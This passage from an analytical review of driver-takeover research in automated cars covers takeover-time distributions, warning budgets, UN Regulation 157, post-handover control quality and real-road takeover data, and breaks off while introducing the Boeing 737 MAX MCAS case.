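The pooled studies provide little evidence on sleeping drivers. In five or fewer studies, drivers who had their eyes closed before the request took an average of 1.19 seconds longer to respond than alert drivers. But people who close their eyes because a researcher asked them to may well be awake and listening for the alarm, so the figure is best read as the delay from starting without a view of the road. A driver who wakes from sleep is also likely to be groggy, and could open their eyes and grip the wheel some time before they can judge whether the next lane is clear.

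Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness out of their main analysis because studies often didn't record it, although they thought it likely to affect takeover time. They also list tiredness and alcohol among the hidden factors that may explain why similar experiments gave different results. They give a sleeping driver as an example of the extreme cases that cause accidents, where takeover times fall beyond the 99.999th percentile. An average can't represent such a case, especially if the driver sleeps through the alarm and so has no takeover time.

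### The slow tail

If a car allowed only the average takeover time, a large minority of drivers would not have taken over when it ran out. The size of that minority depends on the shape of the distribution. Takeover times are skewed to the right because nobody can respond in much less than a second, but there is no natural limit on how long a response can take.

Körber's young drivers in dense traffic show what this means. Their average was 3.52 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.17. A common choice for reaction times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The average and standard deviation are enough to fit one:

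σ² = ln[1 + (1.17 ÷ 3.52)²] = 0.105, so σ = 0.324

μ = ln(3.52) − σ²/2 = 1.206

The median is then e^1.206, or 3.3 seconds. The 95th percentile is e^(1.206 + 1.645 × 0.324), or 5.7 seconds, so one driver in 20 would take longer than that. The natural logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which is (1.946 − 1.206) ÷ 0.324 = 2.28 σ above μ, so about 1.1% of drivers would take more than 7 seconds. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would put only 0.15% of drivers beyond 7 seconds. In 10,000 requests, the lognormal gives about 110 such takeovers and the bell curve about 15.

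Körber's drivers had a time budget of seven seconds, so the experiment could hardly have recorded a longer takeover time. A driver who had done nothing by then would have reached the obstacle.

The 1.1% may be too low. In 14 studies that reported both a mean and a median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher, compared with only about 5% in the fit above. A lognormal with a 12% gap and the same 3.52-second mean has σ = 0.48, which raises the 95th percentile to 6.9 seconds and puts nearly 5% of drivers above 7 seconds. The 12% gap comes from a mixture of experiments and may not suit this one, but it shows how much the tail can change while the mean stays the same.

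Anything that raises the average takeover time also tends to make the slowest responses slower. Across 397 conditions, the average and the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82. If the spread grows in proportion to the average, and a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds, the share of Körber's drivers who would take more than 7 seconds rises from about 1% to about 10%. With the model's smaller estimate of the device's effect, it rises to about 6%.

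Real drivers' reaction times could have a longer tail than any of these calculations suggest. Participants know they are being tested, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through more than one condition. The second takeover in a session is about a second faster than the first, whereas the owner of a reliable car may go weeks between requests. Participants are also usually rested, sober and sitting in a normal driving position. However, real danger may make people respond faster, and owners will know their car's alarm better than participants know the one in a laboratory.

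The most serious problem is that a few drivers' response times may not come from the same distribution. Suppose that 99% of drivers respond like Körber's group, and the other 1% are asleep or have climbed halfway into the back seat, and take 15 seconds. The average rises only from 3.52 to 3.63 seconds, but the share of drivers who take more than 10 seconds rises about 30-fold, from about 0.035% to about 1%. Many takeover studies have around 20 participants, which would give them only an 18% chance of including even one of these slow drivers.

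## How much warning drivers are given and how much they need

Whether a slow response is dangerous depends on how early the car warns the driver. A driver who needs six seconds to take over has one second left to avoid a crash after a seven-second warning, and four after a ten-second one. But the car can only warn about a situation it can't handle once it has detected it. At 120 km/h, a seven-second warning requires detecting the situation 233 m ahead.

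### Five seconds against seven

Many later studies of time budgets build on an experiment that Gold, Damböck and colleagues describe in *Take over!* (2013). Thirty-two BMW employees, aged 28 on average, rode in a moving simulator along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while doing a visually demanding task on a screen. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless an alert told them to take over. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane, revealing an accident in the driver's own lane. At that moment a tone and a symbol signalled the driver to take over. Half of the drivers had five seconds before they would have crashed, and the other half had seven. The middle lane was free, so they could either stop or change lanes. A separate group drove the same route by hand, with no alarm.

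Each driver met the accident only once, which avoided the practice effect that speeds up later takeovers in most studies but made the groups small. After the researchers excluded four drivers who had already noticed the scene, 15 remained with five seconds of warning and 13 with seven. Liang and colleagues list the average times to the first input of either kind.

| | 5 s of warning | 7 s of warning |
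|---|---|---|
| First braking input | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering input | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| First input of either kind | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left after that input | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given two extra seconds of warning took about 0.8 seconds longer to act, which left them 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. At 120 km/h, a driver with 2.90 seconds left has to brake at about 5.8 m/s² to stop before the accident, while 4.1 m/s² is enough with 4.11 seconds left.

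Drivers given five seconds of warning braked more often and checked their mirrors less than the other group. Three of them made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, fewer than half of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a second accident.

Gold and colleagues concluded that a shorter warning makes drivers decide faster but generally worse. The evidence that they decide worse is weaker than the evidence that they decide faster. The difference in peak acceleration between the two warnings was not statistically significant (p = 0.42), and reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 150 drivers in each group. The remaining evidence is the unusual behavior of a handful of drivers.

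The gap between automated and manual driving was much larger. Drivers with seven seconds of warning had about as much time left after their first input as manual drivers for whom the accident appeared five seconds ahead, but their peak acceleration was nearly twice as high. They had lost track of the situation while the car was driving (they were "out of the loop"), and two more seconds did not make up for that. The manual groups had only five and eight usable drivers, but both differences from manual driving were statistically significant.

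Seven seconds has since become a common warning time in experiments with distracted drivers. It was the longer of the two warnings in this experiment, and drivers who received it still performed worse than manual drivers.

### What the pooled experiments show

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, Weaver and DeLucia (2020) pooled 51 experiments from 48 articles. Drivers performed worse when they had been doing another task before the takeover request, particularly if that task used the same mental or physical resources as driving. Weaver and DeLucia found only weak evidence that giving drivers less time impairs takeovers, but still recommended focusing on giving them more.

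The harm could be large even though the evidence for it is weak, because many of the experiments may have been as small as Gold's and researchers disagree about what a good takeover is. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature, some of which conflict. For example, braking very hard keeps the time to collision long, which counts as good, but also means a high deceleration, which counts as bad.

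Goodridge, Gonçalves and Arabian (2026), in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, note that drivers consistently react faster when time is short, whereas studies disagree about whether mental workload delays takeovers. A faster reaction may not shorten the whole takeover. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers in more urgent situations reacted faster but handled the car more harshly and took longer to complete the takeover, especially the recovery at the end.

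### Which budget researchers recommend

In a review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues list experiments whose recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations vary partly because the experiments involved different drivers, roads and speeds. In one study, researchers found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Researchers also judged success differently. In one study, older people were asked what they preferred and chose 45 seconds over 15. In another, researchers wanted takeovers to be quick as well as safe and settled on ten seconds.

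The recommendations also depend heavily on which warning times the researchers tried. In eight of the 11 experiments on the list, the recommended budget was the longest or only one tested. A study that compares four seconds with seven and recommends seven can't show whether ten would be better still.

Liang and colleagues subtract the average takeover time in each study they list from the time budget it recommends. The remainder averages 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, and they suggest from this that the best margin may be two to three times the takeover time. But if most of the recommended budgets are just the longest ones that researchers tried, the remainder mainly reflects which budgets those researchers chose to test. The average remainder also falls to 5.3 seconds without one study that recommended a budget of 15 seconds.

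### Matching the warning to the driver

Liang and colleagues call this margin the takeover buffer, and propose that a car should set each warning separately:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer allows time for the manoeuvre and covers errors in the prediction. Li and colleagues, cited in the review, tested buffers of three to six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

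In the distribution fitted earlier to Körber's drivers in dense traffic, the median driver took over after 3.3 seconds and one in 20 needed more than 5.7. A seven-second warning would leave the median driver 3.7 seconds after taking over, just under Li's four-second minimum, and would leave the slowest 5% less than 1.3 seconds. The car would have to warn drivers 7.3 seconds ahead to give the median driver four seconds, and 9.7 seconds ahead to give 95% of drivers at least four.

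The car has to predict the driver's takeover time before it sends the request. Liang and colleagues rate sensors on the wheel and pedals, and information about traffic and the system's own limits, as well-tested inputs for this prediction, and cameras that track the driver's gaze as still emerging. The prediction must be accurate especially for slow drivers. If the car predicts 3.3 seconds and adds a four-second buffer, but the driver takes 5.7 seconds, only 1.6 seconds of the buffer remain.

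Adapting the warning also can't give a driver more time than the car has. If the sensors find an obstacle seven seconds away, a driver who needs ten seconds will still have only seven. Adapting can help with limits the car knows about well in advance, such as a motorway exit or mapped roadworks, but in those cases the car could give every driver a long warning without predicting anything. The case for adapting the warning therefore depends on whether long warnings do harm.

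### Can a warning be too long?

Liang and colleagues say that drivers can be given too much warning. They describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the warning time grows past the time the driver needs to take over, then peak and decline. They present the curve as qualitative, not fitted to data, and call for experiments with warning times from very short to excessively long.

The claim that longer warnings improve takeovers has reasonable support. Short warnings leave drivers less time to look around and less room to manoeuvre, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with this, although the pooled evidence on takeover quality is weak. The benefit plausibly levels off, since a driver who has finished changing lanes gains nothing from the remaining seconds. In one study that tested warnings of up to 60 seconds, the researchers judged ten seconds acceptable.

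The decline after the peak is much less certain. Liang and colleagues argue that a driver who gets a request long before anything happens may take it for a false alarm and ignore it, and that a long handover is inefficient and may annoy people. They expect safety to stay high after the peak, so the fall in their curve comes mainly from efficiency and the driver's experience. A curve for safety alone would rise and then flatten.

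Some experiments have found that drivers prefer longer warnings only up to a point. Li's drivers preferred the four-second buffer to the longer ones. In an experiment with a two-step warning, drivers preferred seven seconds between the steps, and with nine they paid more attention to their other task. This second result comes closest to showing that a longer warning can reduce attention to driving, because a driver who goes back to a video between the steps has lost some of the benefit of the early notice. By contrast, one group of older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. These findings cover different ranges and kinds of warning, so they can't be combined into a single curve.

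Long takeover times after long warnings are not evidence of decline either, because drivers with time to spare tend to use it.

### Testing the buffer in a simulator

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to measure how large the buffer should be. Fifty-seven drivers aged 18 to 72 sat in a fixed simulator of a car driving itself at 100 km/h along a two-lane motorway. Seven seconds before the car would reach a collision scene, they got three beeps and the message "Please Take Over!" They had to move into the left lane, pass the scene and return to the right.

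Every driver did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre around them and one of three versions of a memory task. A blue box kept changing position on a screen, and drivers pressed a button when it was in the same place as one step earlier in one version and two steps earlier in another. The third version was easier, with no steps to remember. After each takeover, drivers rated their satisfaction and their worry about an accident, and said how many seconds more or less warning they would have liked, up to ten either way.

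No drivers crashed, but heavier traffic made every measure worse. They braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision, felt less satisfied and wanted more time. The harder memory tasks lowered satisfaction, raised perceived risk and brought drivers closer to a collision, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered or how much time they wanted.

The researchers then calculated each driver's buffer as seven seconds minus the takeover time. Drivers were most satisfied and least worried with buffers of five to six seconds. The closest approach to a collision and the sharpest steering did not differ significantly between buffers of four and six seconds, although braking continued to get gentler. The researchers concluded that the best buffer is about five to six seconds and that a longer one adds little.

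The design can't support that conclusion, because the car always gave seven seconds. A driver with a six-second buffer had responded in one second, and a driver with a two-second buffer had taken five, so comparing long and short buffers means comparing fast and slow responses. Skilled drivers on an empty road probably respond quickly and steer smoothly whatever the buffer. To learn whether more time helps slow drivers, the researchers would have had to give them more time. They acknowledge that no participant experienced an adjusted warning.

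The experiment could not test the inverted U either. Drivers had seven seconds of warning and took at least a second or so to respond, so no buffer could be much longer than six seconds, where the supposed peak begins. The closest test uses the time left after the driver finished the evasive manoeuvre. Having more time left was associated with gentler braking and had no significant effect on the other five measures, so there was no sign of harm.

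What drivers asked for is more informative. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and those who had taken longer to respond wanted more:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

A driver who took two seconds to take over wanted about 7.9 seconds of warning, and one who took five wanted about 10.4. The line relating the two times fits the group medians closely (R² = 0.95), but individual drivers would be more scattered.

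The researchers built a rule from these preferences. If the car predicts a takeover time of three seconds or less, it adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds, and otherwise it adds 5.30 seconds. Compared with a fixed seven-second warning, the rule reduced the average error in matching drivers' preferences by 13%. That gain is modest, and the fixed warning was easy to improve on because most drivers had already said that seven seconds was too short. A fixed warning of about nine seconds would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also seem to have tested the rule on the same drivers whose preferences had produced it, using their measured takeover times, whereas a real car would have only a prediction.

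The rule also has an odd step where a slightly slower driver gets almost a second less warning. A driver whom the car expects to take 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds of warning, while one expected to take 3.1 seconds gets 8.4. Liang and colleagues call the work a first step and say it isn't meant for sudden emergencies, such as another car cutting in, when the system should send the request or take evasive action immediately.

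### The ten seconds in the rules

UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request, which it calls a transition demand. The car must keep driving after it issues the demand, and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It may begin this manoeuvre before the ten seconds are up only if the system or the vehicle has a severe fault.

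For an event that the car knows about in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. This sets a minimum warning time. If the car holds its speed *v* for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s²,

minimum time budget = 10 s + v ÷ (2 × 4 m/s²)

The driver gets at least 12.1 seconds of warning at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and at least 14.5 seconds at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s). At the higher speed, the car must issue the demand about 520 m before the limit.

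When something unexpected happens, the regulation requires the car to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may give the driver much less than ten seconds. The car must also be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which the system operates, and must carry out an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. An approved car would therefore have to deal with the accident in Gold's experiment even if the driver did nothing. The five- and seven-second experiments are a better guide to what happens when that protection fails or the driver overrides it by grabbing the wheel.

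Mercedes-Benz's production Level 3 system gives drivers ten seconds, according to Liang and colleagues, which matches the regulation's minimum. That would be enough for almost all of Körber's drivers in dense traffic. Under the two distributions fitted earlier, between 0.04% and 0.8% of them would take longer, although nobody in the experiment did. Drivers who are in no hurry may exceed ten seconds more often. In Eriksson and Stanton's study, the slowest driver who had been reading took 21 seconds, so the car would have started to stop on the motorway before they took over.

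A fixed ten-second warning is easy to check after a crash. Liang and colleagues point out that blame is harder to assign when the warning time varies from driver to driver. If the warning was too short, the manufacturer may be at fault for misjudging the driver. If it was long, the manufacturer may say that the driver was negligent, and the driver may reply that generous warnings had encouraged complacency. Courts would depend on the car's data recorder to settle this, and Liang and colleagues want a standard way of interpreting its logs.

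## Steering and braking after the handover

A driver who puts their hands on the wheel within the time budget may still not be in control of the car. Drivers who are out of the loop can lose track of the traffic, lose their feel for the controls, or both. They may not know about a motorcycle in the next lane, or they may steer or brake by an amount that suited the car when they last drove it, perhaps at half the speed.

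Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British trial of driverless cars, describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson. Drivers responded immediately to the handover signal but braked less effectively than people who had been driving by hand. Venturer attributes the less effective braking to reduced awareness of the situation.

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016), in *Is take-over time all that matters?*, also found that distraction made little difference to how quickly drivers took over, but distracted drivers drove less well afterwards. In a simulator, drivers did everyday tasks, such as writing an email or reading, and then took over in situations that were not emergencies. The result fits the researchers' earlier model, in which drivers may be physically ready to take over before they are mentally ready.

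### Measuring the quality of a takeover

Takeover quality is how well the driver controls the car after taking over. Cao and colleagues sorted the measures in their 71 papers into five groups: the margin to a collision, speed, position in the lane, steering and braking. These are some of the common ones:

| Measure | What it captures | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of lane position | How much the car wanders from side to side | 19 |
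| Minimum time to collision | The smallest margin between the request and the end of the manoeuvre | 17 |
| Steering reversals | How often the driver turns the wheel one way and then back | 8 |
| Peak acceleration or deceleration | How violently the car speeds up or brakes | 7 |
| Collisions | How many drivers crash | 7 |

Lane deviation usually means the standard deviation of lane position. The researcher records the car's distance from the lane centre many times and calculates how far the readings typically stray from their average. A car that stays exactly half a metre off centre scores zero. A driver who changes lanes neatly to avoid an obstacle gets a high score, so the measure only makes sense while the driver is trying to stay in one lane.

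Peak deceleration is the hardest braking after the takeover request. Drivers in Gold's study braked or swerved harder after automated driving than after manual driving, which suggests that they had started late or misjudged the situation. But hard braking is the right response when little time is left, so peak deceleration needs to be judged against the time available.

Minimum time to collision looks the most straightforward, although it can keep falling after a driver has started to brake hard enough. Wang and Zhou give the reason in an equation. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how quickly the closing speed is falling, then

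change in time to collision per second = −1 + (s × b) ÷ c²

Time to collision is *s*/*c*, where *s* is the gap to the obstacle and *c* is the closing speed. If braking reduces the closing speed at a rate *b*, time to collision changes at a rate of *sb*/*c*² − 1. The first term is the effect of braking, and the −1 is there because time to collision falls by one second every second without braking. Time to collision starts to rise only when *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*.

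A driver who is closing on a lorry at 10 m/s and starts to brake when the gap is 20 m has a time to collision of 2 seconds. That time will rise immediately only if the driver brakes at more than 10² ÷ 20 = 5 m/s². At 4 m/s², it falls for another 0.6 seconds, to about 1.9 seconds, and then climbs. The car stops closing on the lorry 7.5 m behind it. The time to collision is therefore lowest after the driver has taken control, even though the driver did nothing wrong after pressing the brake.

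### Forty seconds to settle

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) gives the best-known estimate of how long drivers take to settle. Volunteers used a moving simulator in which the car steered itself and controlled its speed along a three-lane motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. In both drives, the driver then had control for about a minute before the automation came back on.

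The results cover 37 of the 46 people who finished the study because some eye-tracking data were missing. (The paper lists 12 people with missing data, which would leave 34.) The participants' average age was 47, and all had driven in the simulator in two earlier automation studies. The researchers compared the first handover in each drive and divided the minute after it into five-second intervals.

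For about ten seconds after the handover, drivers made few steering corrections and the car drifted little in its lane. Corrections and lane deviation rose sharply between 10 and 15 seconds, and settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers more than a kilometre in 35 seconds.

The car's stability at the start is probably misleading, because the automation had left it pointing along the lane and small errors take time to show. At 70 mph, a car pointing 0.1° off the lane direction drifts about 5 cm a second, or half a metre in ten seconds. Merat and colleagues interpret the first 10 to 15 seconds as a lag before drivers really resumed control.

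When the automation switched off because drivers were looking away, they needed 15 to 20 seconds to bring their attention back to the road centre, and their gaze kept shifting for up to 40 seconds. Gaze was much steadier after the regular six-minute handovers. Drivers also slowed down more after the handovers triggered by inattention, to an average minimum of 26.5 m/s, against 29.5 m/s after the regular ones, probably because nobody was pressing the accelerator when the automation switched off. On a real motorway, the drivers behind would have to react to this slowing.

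Merat and colleagues concluded that people regain control better when they expect the handover. However, distraction could explain the whole difference between the two drives, because the irregular handovers always came when the driver had been looking away for ten seconds, while the regular ones came regardless of where the driver was looking. Lane deviation did not differ significantly between the drives, but drivers made significantly more fine steering corrections after the regular handovers. The researchers interpreted this as better control, although frequent corrections can also be a sign of a more demanding task.

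The curves flattened out after 35 to 40 seconds. The study had no drive in which people steered by hand throughout, so it can't show whether they had returned to their normal standard by then or had simply stopped improving. Nothing dangerous happened during the minute, so it also can't show how well they would have dealt with a hazard. A driver might well avoid a stopped lorry before their steering settles, or hit one afterwards. The figure is a reason to avoid handing over just before a difficult stretch of road, but it doesn't mean that every driver is unsafe for 40 seconds.

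Measured lane deviation also depends on the time window. After the regular handovers, it averaged 0.27 m over the whole manual stretch but settled at between 0.1 and 0.2 m in the five-second slices. A car drifts further in a minute than in five seconds, so comparing lane deviation across studies requires knowing the window length.

### Relearning how far to turn the wheel

Some of the unsteadiness may come from the driver's movements rather than their attention. People learn how far to turn the wheel for a given manoeuvre, and the right amount depends on speed. If a car's turning circle depended only on the angle of its front wheels, the sideways acceleration from a given turn of the steering wheel would grow with the square of speed, so a lane change at 100 km/h would need about a quarter of the steering that the same lane change, done in the same time, needs at 50 km/h. Real cars respond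 less sharply at speed than this, so the difference is smaller but still large.

A driver who speeds up to motorway speed by hand adjusts to the change in steering response without noticing, but one who switches on the automation in slow traffic and takes over at 120 km/h has had no chance to adjust. Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) tested this situation with a real car on a track in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*. They simulated a change of speed by changing the steering ratio, the number of degrees the driver must turn the steering wheel to turn the road wheels by one degree.

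Twenty-two drivers drove a 15-second course with a straight and a lane change, and the car drove itself back to the start after each run (Kubota, 2016, Stanford News). The first four runs used a normal steering ratio of 15:1. The next ten used 2:1, which made the steering 7.5 times as sensitive, and the last six returned to 15:1. The researchers told the drivers about each change, and the drivers could try out the new steering on the straight.

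Despite the warning, their steering in the altered runs differed significantly from before. Harbott told Popular Science that drivers overshot the first big movement and made many more steering oscillations as they corrected for it. When the normal ratio came back, they turned the wheel too little because they had got used to the sensitive steering. Neuroscientists find the same after-effect when they change how a cursor responds to a hand control and then change it back. Drivers who know about the change still need practice to adjust their movements.

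Changing the torque needed to turn the wheel had no such effect, and drivers went back to their previous steering without a period of adaptation. Russell (2015), in *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, reports the same contrast and concludes that drivers adapt their steering based on the angle of the wheel, not the force on it. A carmaker could therefore make the wheel feel heavier or lighter after a handover without much trouble, but a change in how sharply the car turns would matter. Russell also simulated a slippery road and found that how much drivers needed to adapt depended on their driving style. An automated car might plausibly hand over control because the road is slippery, so the car may steer differently just when the driver takes over.

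The change in steering ratio was much larger than most drivers would face. In the simple model above, a 7.5-fold increase in sensitivity is equivalent to driving 2.7 times faster, such as going from 40 to 110 km/h, and a real car would need an even larger increase in speed. Most motorway handovers would happen at close to the speed at which the driver last steered. Every driver completed the lane change even with the altered steering, but the experiment did not test the dangerous case, in which there is a vehicle alongside and only a second or two to spare.

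### Awareness or spare capacity?

Drivers who know what is around them might still handle the car badly if the task takes all their capacity. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of awareness and workload. They used what appears to be the same simulator experiment that tested the takeover buffer. After removing faulty and incomplete records, they had 466 takeovers by 57 drivers.

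Situation awareness here includes anticipating what will happen next as well as knowing what is going on. Spare capacity is the driver's ability to do the task minus what the task demands:

spare capacity = task capability − task demand

After each takeover, drivers answered questions about both. Eye-tracking glasses provided further indicators, such as how often drivers had looked at the road and how long they spent checking their mirrors.

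Liang and colleagues then trained models to predict ten outcomes. Each model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The first models used only drivers' characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style, and later ones added awareness, spare capacity or both. If adding awareness reduced the error in predicting an outcome, awareness carried useful information about it.

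| Outcome | Change in error from adding awareness | Change in error from adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | −9% | Not significant |
| Time to look at the road | −10% | Not significant |
| Time to first deliberate input | −6% | −12% |
| Driver's sense of risk | −13% | −26% |
| Driver's satisfaction | −16% | −37% |
| Whether the driver wanted more time | Not significant | Not significant |
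| Minimum time to collision | Not significant | Not significant |
| Largest steering angle | Not significant | −10% |
| Peak acceleration | Not significant | −14% |
| Peak deceleration | Not significant | −13% |

Awareness helped to predict drivers' quick, almost automatic responses. Drivers with little spare capacity braked, accelerated and steered harder, and once the models included spare capacity, adding awareness no longer made a significant difference to any measure of handling. Liang and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results, including one by Jia and colleagues in which better awareness did not necessarily lead to better takeovers.

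The separation is less clear than it looks in the table. Drivers rated their own ability to react, adjust their speed and change lanes after the takeover. A driver who has just braked violently has good reason to say that the task was hard, so the rough takeover may have caused the low rating. This is especially likely for satisfaction, where one opinion about the takeover is used to predict another.

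The models also left out traffic, although drivers braked and steered harder in heavier traffic and probably checked their mirrors more. The spare-capacity measures may have improved the predictions partly because they reflected how much traffic there was.

Liang and colleagues say that drivers' characteristics mainly determine the minimum time to collision. The table shows only that adding the other information didn't improve on a model based on those characteristics. To show that the characteristics matter, the researchers would have to compare that model with a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone.

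Despite these doubts, the result is a useful warning for designers of driver monitoring. A camera check that the driver is looking at the road may predict a prompt button press quite well but predict poorly whether the driver can handle the situation that follows.

### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou collected takeovers from ordinary driving in Level 2 cars, whereas simulator studies usually start with an alarm and an obstacle that the researchers chose. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, on 2,585 drives in 99 car models. The cars ran software based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Some recordings come from Wang and Zhou's own drives around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the rest. Openpilot was driving in about a third of the clips, and in the others it recorded while the manufacturer's system drove.

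Each 20-second clip runs from ten seconds before the automation disengaged to ten seconds after. It combines video of the road ahead with the car's speed, the driver's steering and pedal inputs, and measurements of the vehicle in front.

Most of these takeovers had nothing to do with a failure. In 60% of the dataset, the driver was turning (4,192 clips), stopping for something like a red light (3,090) or changing lanes (2,581). Simple rules flagged the likely cases, and reviewers then watched the video to sort them. After they also removed unclear cases, 6,206 takeovers remained in which the driver was keeping to the lane or following another vehicle. A blind check of 325 clips gave the same label 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only moderate at 0.53, so the remaining set probably includes some planned manoeuvres and lacks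 some real interventions.

Drivers braked or steered before the system disengaged in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved either action, and in those cases the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the automation off, so the order partly reflects how the car's software works.

Wang and Zhou found 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Across all takeovers with a usable measurement, the median of this minimum fell from 12.8 seconds before to 8.7 seconds after. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

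That does not mean that taking over made things worse. Drivers tend to step in when a gap is shrinking, so the time to collision is often already falling when the system disengages. It keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough, as in the lorry example, and the 78.5% includes any further fall, whether of a tenth of a second or five seconds. Nobody knows what would have happened if the automation had stayed on, as Wang and Zhou acknowledge. The 1.2 seconds is the low point of an average curve, not a reaction time, and it depends on the brakes and the vehicle ahead as well as on the driver.

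The conflicts lasted a median of 2.1 seconds, and about three-quarters were over within five seconds. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as over when the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead, or the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, for at least a second. These estimates assume that conflicts that dropped out of the recording, for example because the sensors lost the vehicle ahead, would have lasted about as long as the others.

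A small share of takeovers were much more serious. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 with a very small margin, unusual movement or a strong response from the driver. Most commonly, in 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its lane. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover, and in 17% the driver braked harder than 5 m/s². In 97 of the 323, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded data. The recordings can't show which part of the system was at fault.

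The researchers also fitted an equation to how people braked in 822 takeovers where they kept following the same vehicle:

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × looming

Here *v* is the car's speed in m/s, *s* is the gap in metres, and looming is the closing speed divided by the gap. The full version adds a delay of about a third of a second. For a car at 30 m/s, 50 m behind a lorry doing 20 m/s, the formula gives about 3.4 m/s², whereas braking at 1 m/s² would just avoid a collision if the driver started at once. Drivers in the dataset also generally braked harder than they needed to.

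Wang and Zhou used the equation to estimate what a person would have done during the second before each moment of assisted driving. Drivers were more likely to take over when looming in the real car exceeded the equation's prediction. Each 0.01 per second of excess raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. Prediction improved only slightly, with accuracy rising from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result is consistent with drivers taking over when the car brakes later than they would, which is also why developers may want to train on what people do after a takeover.

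Wang and Zhou suggest that a car should keep assessing the danger after its automation disengages. Some cars already have dynamic brake support, which adds braking when the driver brakes too weakly. Wang and Zhou do not propose a rule for when it should act. A falling time to collision isn't enough reason for it to act, because that time can fall even while the driver is braking adequately.

The drivers in the dataset chose to install an open-source system and share their recordings, so they are probably more interested in automation than most owners, and perhaps better at judging its limits. A few of them also contributed far more clips than others. The data include no reported video of the driver, so it is unclear whether a driver who responded late was looking at a phone or was watching and waiting for the car to brake.

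The paper doesn't compare the takeovers with crashes, so it doesn't show how often a time to collision of two seconds ends in a crash. Every clip contains a takeover, so supervisors who never noticed the problem are left out. The clips end ten seconds after disengagement, too soon to confirm or refute the 35 to 40 seconds that Merat's drivers took to settle.

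## When the supervisor must first diagnose the fault

A driver who sees a stopped lorry ahead can see both the danger and how to respond. Pilots and control-room operators may know within a second or two that something is wrong but not what it is, because one fault can set off several alarms and one alarm can have several causes. Diagnosis time is the time between noticing a problem and identifying it well enough to choose the right response. People often act before they have finished diagnosing, so their first deliberate input, which ends the reaction time measurement in a driving study, may be the wrong one.

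### Four seconds on paper

To certify an airliner, a manufacturer has to estimate how serious each possible failure would be, which depends on how the pilots respond. According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, presumes that pilots will recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure for it within four seconds. The stabiliser is the small horizontal wing at the tail, which pilots adjust, or trim, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the control column. In a runaway, the trim motor drives the stabiliser towards one end of its travel by itself.

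Boeing relied on that presumption when it added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. MCAS trimmed the nose down whenever a sensor showed too steep an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to disconnect the motor with two cutout switches.

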